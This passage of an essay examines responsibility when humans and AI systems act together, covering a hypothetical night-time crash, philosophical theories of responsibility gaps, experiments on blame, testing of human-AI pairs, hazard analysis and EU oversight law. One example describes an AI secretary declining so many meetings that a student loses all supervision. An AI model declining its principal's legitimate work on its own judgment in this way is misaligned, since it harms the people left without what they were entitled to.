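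| There can be a wrong without a wrongdoer | The patient may have been wronged, though Estlund's definition does not show this | Some moral requirements do not apply to anyone |
| A group can be at fault when no member is | The practice or the clinic might be at fault, but the two prescribers do not form a group agent | An organisation can deserve blame when everyone in it is innocent |

Judging the collaboration as well as the acts is compatible with any of the last four positions. Even a person who thinks someone is always at fault can find out who only by examining how the prescribers were connected.

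## Who answers for the outcome when no one acted wrongly

A medical board can find out what to change by examining how the doctor and the online clinic were connected. But the patient, like the pedestrian in the night-time crash, may also want someone to answer for the injury.

Suppose that nobody involved in the crash was careless. The carmaker tested the dashboard symbol at night on 3,000 drivers, and all of them braked. It also mailed every owner a warning that the car leaves braking to the driver at night, but this driver's letter went missing. The instructor taught an approved course written before the night-time mode existed.

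### Blame, explanation, repair and liability

If the pedestrian asks who is responsible, they could be asking who deserves blame, who must explain what happened, who must make up for the harm, or whom a court would order to pay. These questions can have different answers.

Blame has the strictest conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, most accounts require at least that a person had some control over the outcome and could have known the possible consequences. The driver controlled the brakes but did not know that the car would leave the braking to them. The carmaker knew how the car behaved but did not know that this driver had missed the warning. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case in which it seems someone should answer for the harm but no one meets the usual conditions for blame.

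The duty to explain does not depend on fault in the same way. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who delegate work to an AI agent must answer for harms their role required them to guard against, even if they did everything right. In one example, a research leader's AI secretary declines so many meetings that a student loses all supervision. The student can demand an answer, and the leader may argue that the refusals were justified, or admit that they were a mistake and offer an excuse. The leader is open to blame only if both replies fail.

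The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they could not foresee, because they had no opportunity to act on the reasons against it. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper, replies that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that kind. By this reasoning, both the driver and the carmaker owe the pedestrian an explanation. Baum and colleagues add that responsibility "is not a pie", so the driver's answer does not reduce what the carmaker owes.

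Buddeberg (2026) points out in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that if no one understands how an AI system reached a result, a human supervisor cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people used the system. Baum and colleagues think the injured person is still entitled to an answer.

A duty to repair harm can also exist without blame. Someone who trips and breaks a neighbour's window normally offers to pay for it. The carmaker has a stronger reason to pay, because it earned money by selling cars that exposed pedestrians to this risk, and it can spread the cost across those sales. If it sold 100,000 cars, compensation of £500,000 would come to £5 per car.

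Legal liability depends on the country and the date. Under *strict liability*, which is common for defective products and damage by animals, the injured person does not have to prove intention or negligence. Under other rules, they may have to prove fault. The rules for AI are also changing. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

The table compares the crash with a version in which somebody is clearly to blame:

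| | Nobody was careless, and strict liability applies | An engineer hid failed tests, and the deadline for suing has passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Who deserves blame?** | Nobody | The engineer |
| **Who must explain?** | The driver and the carmaker | The engineer and the carmaker |
| **Who ought to repair the harm?** | The carmaker | The engineer and the carmaker |
| **Who is legally liable?** | The carmaker | Nobody |

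### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people were at fault. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed and what excuses they had, rather than simply holding the person at the top or the whole group responsible.

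Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* gives the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Medical staff, managers and politicians all made mistakes, but many may bear only a little responsibility because they contributed little, worked under pressure or did not fully understand the situation. Their shares of responsibility may not match the scale of the harm.

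The crash raises a harder problem, because Thompson's method would excuse everyone. Four proposals try to say who is responsible in such cases.

### Making every contributor responsible

Floridi proposes *faultless responsibility*. Every agent whose action helped to cause the harm is fully responsible for it by default, whatever the agent intended. He takes the idea from neural networks, where training works backwards from an error and adjusts the connections that produced it. In a society, the procedure has five steps:

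1. Identify the harmful joint result.
2. Identify all the agents that helped to cause it.
3. Hold each of them fully responsible.
4. Change their behaviour, through laws, incentives or social pressure.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

If everyone knows the rule in advance, and knows that the others know it, they may restrain each other and prevent the harm altogether.

Floridi illustrates the default rule with two Dutch court cases. Two cyclists may ride side by side in the Netherlands, but three may not. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third joins, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. In 1931 it had ruled differently about boats on a river, where up to three could moor side by side. When a fourth joined them, only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move. Floridi therefore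 allows exceptions to the default rule.

An invented example shows why he does not simply divide the responsibility. Suppose any one of ten agents could prevent a harm worth 100 by taking a precaution that costs 15. If each is responsible for a tenth of the harm, each stands to lose only 10 and has too little reason to act. Making each responsible for all of it gives them enough reason, but unless they agree on who will act, all ten may take the precaution and spend 150 to prevent a harm worth 100.

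Floridi recognises the danger that careful cyclists might never ride in pairs, and that people might avoid useful projects in case they become responsible for the results. He suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks and sometimes making responsibility proportional to an agent's ability to prevent the harm.

The main objection is that the rule is unfair to people who could not have known better. Floridi replies that some responsibility is tragic and unfair, and that in other cases public notice of the rule gives people fair warning. He also says the rule is meant to prevent harm, not to blame or punish, although he describes responsible agents as open to blame. The objection is strong against blaming the driver but much weaker against expecting the driver to help prevent another crash.

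### Basing responsibility on supervision

Cañas calls mutual supervision between partners *co-supervision* and ties each partner's responsibility for the other to how well it supervises. He wants to use psychological research to set the limits of a person's responsibility.

Taken literally, the claim that responsibility increases with supervision implies that people can become less responsible by paying less attention. Suppose one driver watches the car carefully for an hour and misses a single error, while another falls asleep. The first driver supervised better and so would bear more responsibility for what the car did. Cañas can avoid this result by basing responsibility on how well each driver *could* have supervised. The sleeping driver would then bear more responsibility, unless they had a good excuse for falling asleep.

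If a design makes supervision impossible, neither partner is responsible for the other, and Cañas would attribute the harm to the design. A design cannot apologise or pay compensation, though its designer can. But if the designer took due care, there is still nobody to blame. Assigning the car a share of the responsibility raises the same difficulty. The car may keep a record that helps explain the crash, but only a person or an organisation can compensate the pedestrian.

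### Holding a mixed group culpable

Storrs-Fox discusses organisations with both human and AI members, and assumes that an organisation can be a group agent and deserve blame. He argues that culpability requires some grasp of moral matters, which is why we do not blame a dog for dirtying a carpet. He thinks that current AI systems lack this grasp, but that a mixed group can have it through its human members.

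That is not enough to make the group culpable for everything it does. The group must also have been able to apply its moral understanding to the particular action, which requires people to have a suitable role in producing it. Suppose an AI system at one carmaker recommends software updates, and an engineer has a week to study the test results and can stop a release. At another carmaker, the AI system releases the updates itself and sends an engineer a monthly list. The first company could be culpable for a dangerous update. The second might not be, although it could still be culpable for adopting that procedure if people chose it.

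Storrs-Fox objects to blaming only the human members as a group, because they may not form one. A company's left-handed employees usually have no goals as a group and do not act together, and that would not change if AI systems replaced all their right-handed colleagues.

A company could exploit this view by removing people from decisions it does not want to be blamed for. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and company leaders should ensure that people hold the right positions, and that AI agents should as far as possible act only as members of mixed groups. His essay does not specify which positions those are, so his advice is hard to apply to a real company. The premise that AI systems cannot grasp moral matters is open to the same doubt as Miller's similar claim about robots.

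### Sharing the task of preventing harm

Buddeberg distinguishes liability for an action from the duty to look after something and from the duty to justify one's conduct to others. She thinks debates about AI focus too much on liability. Following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she argues that people share a responsibility to identify problems, discuss them publicly and make sure someone is assigned to solve them.

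She also draws on Iris Marion Young's account of sweatshops. Young noticed that people escape liability by saying they did not know, were working for somebody else or were powerless. In her *social connection model*, everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if these excuses protect them from blame. What each person should do depends on their position and power. Young includes the victims, who have knowledge and a motive that others lack but often need help from people with more power.

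Buddeberg applies this to the poorly paid workers who prepare data for AI systems, and to the companies and users who benefit from their work. A single crash is not obviously this kind of structural injustice. It would be closer to one if carmakers regularly tested their systems on drivers and left pedestrians to bear the risk.

One objection to shared responsibility is that each person can easily ignore it. Floridi warns of cases in which "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". Apel partly answers this by requiring that somebody be given the task, but someone still has to organise the discussion that assigns it. Buddeberg's proposal also does not determine who should compensate the pedestrian, which is one reason she intends it to supplement individual liability, not replace it.

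### Accepting some gaps

Another possibility is to accept that nobody is to blame, as Köhler does for low-risk harms that occur despite due care. One argument for this view is that blaming an innocent driver would add a second injustice to the pedestrian's injury.

A company could misuse this argument to avoid explaining the crash or paying for it, but it should do both even if no one is to blame. The carmaker's successful test did not prove that every driver would understand the symbol. If one driver in 1,000 would misread it, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that all 3,000 drivers in the test would brake. At that rate, about 100 of the carmaker's 100,000 customers would misread it. Selling the car might still be reasonable if it prevented many more injuries by day, but the carmaker should set aside money for the people the car injures.

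The excuse also holds only until the carmaker learns why the driver misread the symbol. If it then leaves the symbol unchanged, it is at fault for the next such crash. The same limit applies to chatbot developers who have read Bean and colleagues' results.

### Four verdicts on the crash

The four proposals reach different conclusions about the driver and the carmaker:

| | Driver | Carmaker | Does a gap in blame remain? |
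|---|---|---|---|
| **Floridi** | Fully responsible by default, perhaps with an exception | Fully responsible | No, if responsibility includes blame |
| **Cañas** | Little or no responsibility for the car's failure to brake | Responsible for the design of the interaction | Yes, if the carmaker took due care |
| **Storrs-Fox** | Outside the theory, which concerns groups | Could be culpable for a wrong act, but did nothing wrong here | Yes |
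| **Buddeberg** | Should help to expose the problem | Should help to solve it, with more power to do so | Yes |

Floridi's verdict on the driver depends on which court case the crash resembles. Like the cyclists, the driver could easily have prevented the harm, in the driver's case by braking. But the cyclists could see that there were three of them, while the driver had no sign that the car would not stop. That difference is a good reason to make an exception for the driver. The pedestrian needs an exception too, because being in the road was also a cause of the collision. If causation were the only test, the pedestrian would be fully responsible for the injury under Floridi's default.

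Cañas's verdict is the most sensitive to the facts. If the warning letter had arrived and the driver had ignored it, the driver could have supervised the car and would bear much more responsibility. Storrs-Fox's theory would still not apply, because the driver and the car do not form a group agent.

The pedestrian might find Buddeberg's answer frustrating, since it concerns what people should do next. But it includes people a search for blame would leave out, such as other drivers who had noticed that the car did not brake at night, and regulators who could collect their reports. The carmaker could still pay compensation and change the symbol under any of the four verdicts.

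### How people assign responsibility

Psychologists have studied whom people hold responsible. In 2019, Shank and DeSanti described to participants four real cases in which an AI system did something that would count as a moral violation if a person did it. In different versions, a person decided alone, an AI system decided alone, a person monitored the AI system, or the AI system advised a person. Participants faulted people who monitored an AI system less than people who decided alone or on its advice. In both the monitoring and advice versions, they faulted the AI system less than they faulted the person.

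Awad and Levine (2020) tested a case much like Cañas's, in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person. In the first study, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 68 out of 100 when machines filled both roles. When a person shared control, it fell to 57.2 if the machine was the main driver and 53.4 if it was the backup.

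*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) studied an AI assistant that only gives warnings. In the main study, 746 people read about a driver with such an assistant and rated how far they agreed that each was responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, the driver's average rating was 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the active assistant's. When the driver avoided the crash, the active assistant got about as much credit as the driver.

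Another 194 people read about a crash with a warning device that did not use AI. Activating this device did not shift responsibility to it, and participants rated it 110 points less responsible than the driver. Yet participants in the main study had also described the AI assistant as a tool. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the steering wheel.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite effect. In four experiments with about 1,800 people in total, participants read that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with loan applications. The first member was always human, the second was either a human or an AI system, and nothing indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score assigned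 more of it to the first member.

| Experiment | First member | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Another employee | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4: discrimination | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |
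| 4: discrimination | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people regard AI systems as less autonomous. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

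The results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver with an active AI assistant to a driver without one, and some of the responsibility fell on the assistant. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, and less responsibility fell on the AI partner. A person may therefore seem less responsible when working with an AI system than when working alone, but more responsible than when working with a human colleague.

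None of these experiments shows who is responsible for a faultless crash. Awad and Levine's stories always included a mistake by at least one driver, and Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that an audit had found the team responsible. Even a perfect test of the faultless case would only measure people's opinions, which can change for irrelevant reasons. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* reports an experiment that sometimes gave an AI system a name, age, height and hobby. Participants who saw its mind as more human tended to blame it more and the company less, although such details would not reduce a carmaker's duty to design a clear symbol.

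Such opinions still have consequences, because jurors may share them. Awad and Levine warn that juries could be too lenient towards faulty machines when a human driver has also made a mistake, so they suggest that national safety rules may work better than standards that develop verdict by verdict.

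## How to assess a human-AI system as a whole

The national safety rules that Awad and Levine suggest would need a test that regulators can apply before a crash. Testing the car and the driver separately would not have predicted the night-time crash, because both did what their roles required. A regulator would also have to test them together and check what happens to pedestrians, as well as whether the car and the driver each follow their rules.

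### Testing the person, the AI system and the pair

The basic test compares what people achieve alone, what the AI system achieves alone, and what people achieve with the system. Bean and colleagues made similar comparisons in their trial of medical chatbots and found that the models did much better alone than when participants used them.

Suppose an AI system reads hospital scans and makes a mistake in 5 per cent of them. A doctor reviews every reading, corrects 60 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the correct readings. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of its correct readings that the doctor overrides. The pair's error rate is then

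*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* = 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.058.

The pair misreads 5.8 per cent of scans. The AI system would do better alone, because in every 10,000 scans the doctor corrects 300 of its mistakes but introduces 380 new ones. If the doctor alone would misread 12 per cent, a hospital that skipped the AI-only test would find that errors had fallen by about half, and would probably call the collaboration a success.

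The review reduces errors only if (1 − *e*)*f* is less than *ec*. Here the doctor would have to override fewer than about 3.2 per cent of the correct readings. This becomes harder as the system improves. The same doctor would reduce a system's error rate from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent, but would more than double the errors of a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. A hospital needs to repeat the test when it upgrades its system, even if the doctors and their instructions stay the same.

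Each override can be subjectively right if the doctor has grounds to doubt the reading and doesn't know how often overrides are correct. Only 44 per cent of them are correct, and once the hospital measures this and tells the doctor, the habit of overriding is harder to justify.

Some mistakes do more harm than others, so counting them is not enough. If the 300 corrected mistakes were missed tumours, and the 380 new ones only led to unnecessary second scans, patients would have good reason to prefer the pair. Medical researchers therefore report the share of ill people a test detects separately from the share of healthy people it clears. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* combined 23 studies and reported both shares. With AI assistance, clinicians detected 79 per cent of cancers, compared with 66 per cent without it, and correctly cleared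 87 per cent of the other patients, compared with 82 per cent, although the overall difference was not statistically significant.

### What experiments have found

Most experiments can't show whether a human-AI pair did better than the AI system alone, because the researchers never tested the system by itself. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They carried out a similar analysis of experiments with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is medium.

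| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair compared with people alone** | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| **Pair compared with the better of the two alone** | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| **Results available for the second comparison** | 370 | 171 |

On average, then, AI systems helped people, but the better partner would have done better alone. Fewer than 9 per cent of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis could be used for the comparison with the better partner. That comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever partner happened to be lucky. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

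The averages hide large differences between experiments. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI system was right 73 per cent of the time, and together they reached 69 per cent. When people classified pictures of birds with the same kind of help, they scored 81 per cent alone, the system scored 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Across the experiments, pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI system alone when the system was stronger.

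Several studies from 2026 found that people and AI did better together than either did alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5 per cent right alone, and GPT-4o got 71 per cent. Talking to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pairs beat GPT-4o alone. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 39 per cent by itself, raised people's accuracy by 16 points. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered 81.7 per cent of quiz questions correctly. The people alone knew little more than a third of the answers, and using the team's best AI for each question, chosen with hindsight, would have got about three quarters right.

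The results may differ partly because of whether people can question the AI system. When Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received written advice but could not reply to it, human-AI pairs did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern on 122 questions on which the AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong.

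It also matters whether the human and the AI make the same mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups did best because human and AI errors tended to cancel out. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate if both rely on much the same evidence and the person treats the AI's answer as independent confirmation.

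An evaluator also has to choose test participants who represent the system's users. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task, so the people who do best alone are not always those who do best with AI. A hospital that tests a system with only its most experienced doctors may learn little about how its other doctors will use it.

### Why adding a human check is not enough

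The formula assumes that the reviewer tries to correct mistakes. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested whether people do try when the question is an ethical one, using online experiments with two arrangements. In one, a person made the decision and a machine could correct it, and people decided much as they did when another human could correct them. In the other, the machine decided and a person could correct it, and people took advantage of the machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them.

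An average correction rate can hide a bias in which mistakes a reviewer corrects. Suppose a pricing system makes 500 mistakes, half of which overcharge customers and half of which undercharge them. The manager who reviews the prices earns a bonus on sales, and corrects 90 per cent of the undercharges but only 10 per cent of the overcharges. The manager has corrected half of all the mistakes, but 225 of the 250 overcharged customers still pay too much.

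The manager acts wrongly here, so this is not one of Cañas's cases. It is still a reason to test the manager and the pricing system together, since someone testing only the pricing system would count the manager as a safeguard without finding out what the manager does.

Other evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who answered calls about possible child abuse and used a program that scored the risk. The staff were less likely to follow the program when it displayed a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had professional experience and, unlike the pricing manager, nothing obvious to gain from a wrong score.

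Krügel and colleagues think their results favour letting the person decide and the machine correct. This may suit decisions in which the main danger is temptation, but it can lead to more errors if the machine is the more accurate partner. Suppose the doctor who is wrong about 12 per cent of scans reads them first, and the AI system then corrects 60 per cent of their mistakes and wrongly overrides 4 per cent of their correct readings. The pair is wrong about 8.3 per cent of scans, compared with 5.8 per cent when the doctor reviews the system's readings.

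### Accidents in which no part fails

A trial with a few hundred drivers would probably miss an accident that happens once in a million journeys. Engineers look for such accidents in advance. One approach, *systems safety*, is closely associated with the American engineer Nancy Leveson and starts from the premise that an accident can occur even when no component has failed, as with the two medicines.

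*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates two groups, such as ill and healthy patients. The paper argues that good scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but do not establish safety, because they describe only the model and not the whole system in which people use it. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it argued that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

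Drawing on famous disasters, Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the dangers beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. An accident may therefore be someone's fault even if every component worked, and an investigator still has to ask who knew that the components did not fit together.

### A hazard analysis of the night-time crash

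Leveson's method for finding such problems, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. A carmaker could have used it to analyze the night-time crash scenario before selling the car.

The first step is to name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is an injury to someone on the road. The hazard is that the car keeps moving towards a pedestrian while neither the driver nor the system brakes. So either the driver or the system must always brake in time.

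The second step is to list who controls what and what information each receives. The system controls the brakes by day and receives data from its sensors. The driver controls the brakes through the pedal and relies on the road, the dashboard symbol and the feeling of the car slowing down. The carmaker controls the specification and the symbol, and learns about problems from complaints and crash reports. This list already shows a weakness in the driver's information, since the symbol is the same whether or not the car is about to brake.

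In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each command could be dangerous. It might be missing, it might come when it does harm, it might come at the wrong moment, or it might last too long or stop too soon. Each unsafe interaction calls for a constraint on the design:

| Problem | Unsafe interaction | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | At night, the system leaves the braking to a driver who is waiting for the car to brake | The symbol must show who has to brake |
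| Harmful | The system brakes hard for a shadow while a lorry is close behind | A second sensor must confirm the obstacle before the system brakes hard |
| Too late | The system asks the driver to brake when there is no longer room to stop | The request must leave enough time for a slow driver |
| Stops too soon | The driver touches the pedal lightly, and the system releases the brakes | The system must keep braking until the driver is braking at least as hard |

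Engineers can quantify some of these constraints. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop. A driver who first waits one second to see whether the car will brake needs about 14 metres more. If the sensors cannot detect pedestrians more than 40 metres away at night, the design is safe only if the driver knows the rule.

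The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe interaction could happen, including when everything works. A warning letter might go missing. An instructor might teach a course written before the night-time mode existed, or a driver might use the system for months by day and then drive home late. All three happened in the lead-up to the crash. The carmaker could build an explanation of the night-time mode into the car and keep the system off after dark until the driver has confirmed the rule.

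STPA does not give the probability of an accident, and it depends on the imagination of the people who carry it out. It also covers only the losses they list. A carmaker that listed only injuries to its customers could complete all four steps without considering the pedestrian. Similarly, the lender whose letters exploited confused customers would have had to list "a customer is worse off after taking a loan" as a loss before any analysis could have helped.

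### Meaningful human control

Some ethicists would ask whether the driver was really in control. Their term, *meaningful human control*, comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no universally accepted definition. The most influential account, by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons. Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and knows they are responsible.

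The night-time car does badly on tracking because its behaviour after dark did not respond to the driver's reason for braking, which was the pedestrian's safety. Tracing is less clear, because the engineers understood the night-time mode but were not in the car, and the driver did not understand it.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure such control in a driving simulator. They started from four properties that other researchers had derived from the two conditions:

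1. The system operates only in circumstances where it is morally acceptable for it to do so.
2. The person and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
3. The person has the ability and the authority to control the result.
4. Someone who is aware of being responsible stands behind each of the system's actions.

Twenty-four people overtook traffic on a two-lane road in a car that held its speed and helped to steer. On every automated drive, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. In one mode, the driver and the car both applied force to the steering wheel throughout, which resembles blending. In the other, a form of switching, the driver took over completely by turning the wheel hard enough. After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible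 and understood by the car, among other things. The researchers did not test the first property because it was the same in both modes.

Drivers reacted faster and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist when they shared the wheel with the car. George and colleagues also predicted 15 relationships between what drivers did and how they felt, but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt understood. Contrary to one of their predictions, drivers tended to feel more in control on drives where they had reacted more slowly.

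The participants were all students and researchers at one university, aged 23 to 36, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The results are still a good reason not to measure control by asking people whether they have it, because some drivers felt that the car understood them when it was following a fixed path.

Human control can also conflict with accuracy. The doctor who reviews scans can override any of the AI's readings, and these overrides result in more wrong readings for patients. Someone who values human control for its own sake may accept a few more errors to keep it, and the three-way test shows how many more there are.

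### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and lending. According to the law's text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page states.

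Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendments also took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead carry the high-risk requirements over into the separate law on machines, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains. Cars were already outside the full regime, so the night-time car would not come directly under Article 14.

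Article 14 covers how the person and the AI system work together, including the interface, the overseer's understanding, automation bias and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It requires companies to enable good oversight, but does not require anyone to show that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. Suppose the developer of the scan-reading system provides clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and the hospital trains its doctors and gives them authority. Both could then argue that they have met the requirements of the two articles, even though errors have risen from 5 to 5.8 per cent.

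A strict regulator could reply that oversight is not effective if it adds mistakes. That is a reasonable reading of "effectively", and a company could hardly answer this objection without testing its system with real users.

When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But the second check adds little if both people make the same mistakes, as with the three banks that bought the same lending program. Both could misidentify someone from the same misleading photographs, and only a test of the whole procedure would reveal this.

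### Where the system ends, and how much of it to test

An evaluator has to decide what belongs to the system. Kroll and colleagues include the model, the interface, the users, the managers' incentives and even the organisation's culture. This wide boundary would cover the lost letter and the outdated driving course, but no regulator could examine everything inside it for every product. A narrow boundary would leave out too much, and two prescribers who have never heard of each other would be assessed separately. It helps to start from the loss. If the loss is a dangerous reaction to medicines, the system has to include everyone who can prescribe to the same patient, whether or not they see themselves as working together.

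With 10 kinds of user, 6 kinds of task, 5 versions of the software and 4 ways of presenting its advice, there are 1,200 combinations to test. Reliably detecting the difference between 5 and 5.8 per cent takes about 8,300 scans, even if the evaluator scores the system and the pair on the same scans. Testing every combination would therefore take about 10 million reviews, so evaluators have to choose. They can use a hazard analysis to identify the combinations most likely to hurt someone.

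Users' behaviour also changes after the test. Suppose the doctor comes to trust the scan-reading system over several months, and now corrects only 30 per cent of its mistakes but wrongly overrides only 1 per cent of its correct readings. The pair's error rate falls from 5.8 to about 4.5 per cent, but the number of the system's own mistakes that reach patients rises from 200 to 350 in every 10,000 scans. If those mistakes are missed tumours, patients are worse off even though the pair makes fewer errors overall.

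Doctors who rely on a system may also lose some of their own skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) included studies of how clinicians perform without AI after a period of using it, because a model's accuracy does not show that its users reason more accurately. A loss of skill would also distort the three-way test. The doctors' results without AI would get worse, so the pair would seem a bigger improvement even if its own results had not changed. Hospitals should therefore keep doctors' results from before the system was introduced.

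### What tests of the parts still achieve

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects more generally to testing one level at a time. Großmann argues that aligned AI systems, meaning ones that behave in accordance with human intentions or values, can form a harmful group, and that even an aligned group can harm a society once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives. On this view, success at one level never guarantees success at the next, so a human-AI pair that passes the three-way test in one hospital could still cause harm when every hospital adopts the same system.

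Großmann cites Shen and colleagues' study of AI teams, but they found a smaller ethical gap on most tasks with a newer model, which suggests that improving the parts can help the whole, even if it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Großmann accepts that alignment is an important way to control risk. His claim that it cannot be solved relies partly on worst-case mathematical results, which he acknowledges do not rule out success with narrow, well-defined tasks.

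Under strict conditions, a system is guaranteed to meet its specification if its parts and the rules connecting them all meet theirs. Gopinath (2026) proves this in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* with the help of the proof-checking program Lean. In his approach, each part has rules about what it may do, and a joint step goes ahead only if every part agrees and the step meets a further set of shared conditions. Gopinath agrees that testing a model alone cannot establish how it will behave in every combination, so he checks the connections as well.

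For the two medicines, the connecting rule would be the pharmacy's check for dangerous combinations. Gopinath also requires a system to remain capable of useful work, since a pharmacy could prevent every reaction by dispensing nothing. Applying this approach to people is difficult because there is no proof that they will follow the rules. Gopinath points out that engineers still have to show separately that a real system matches the model.

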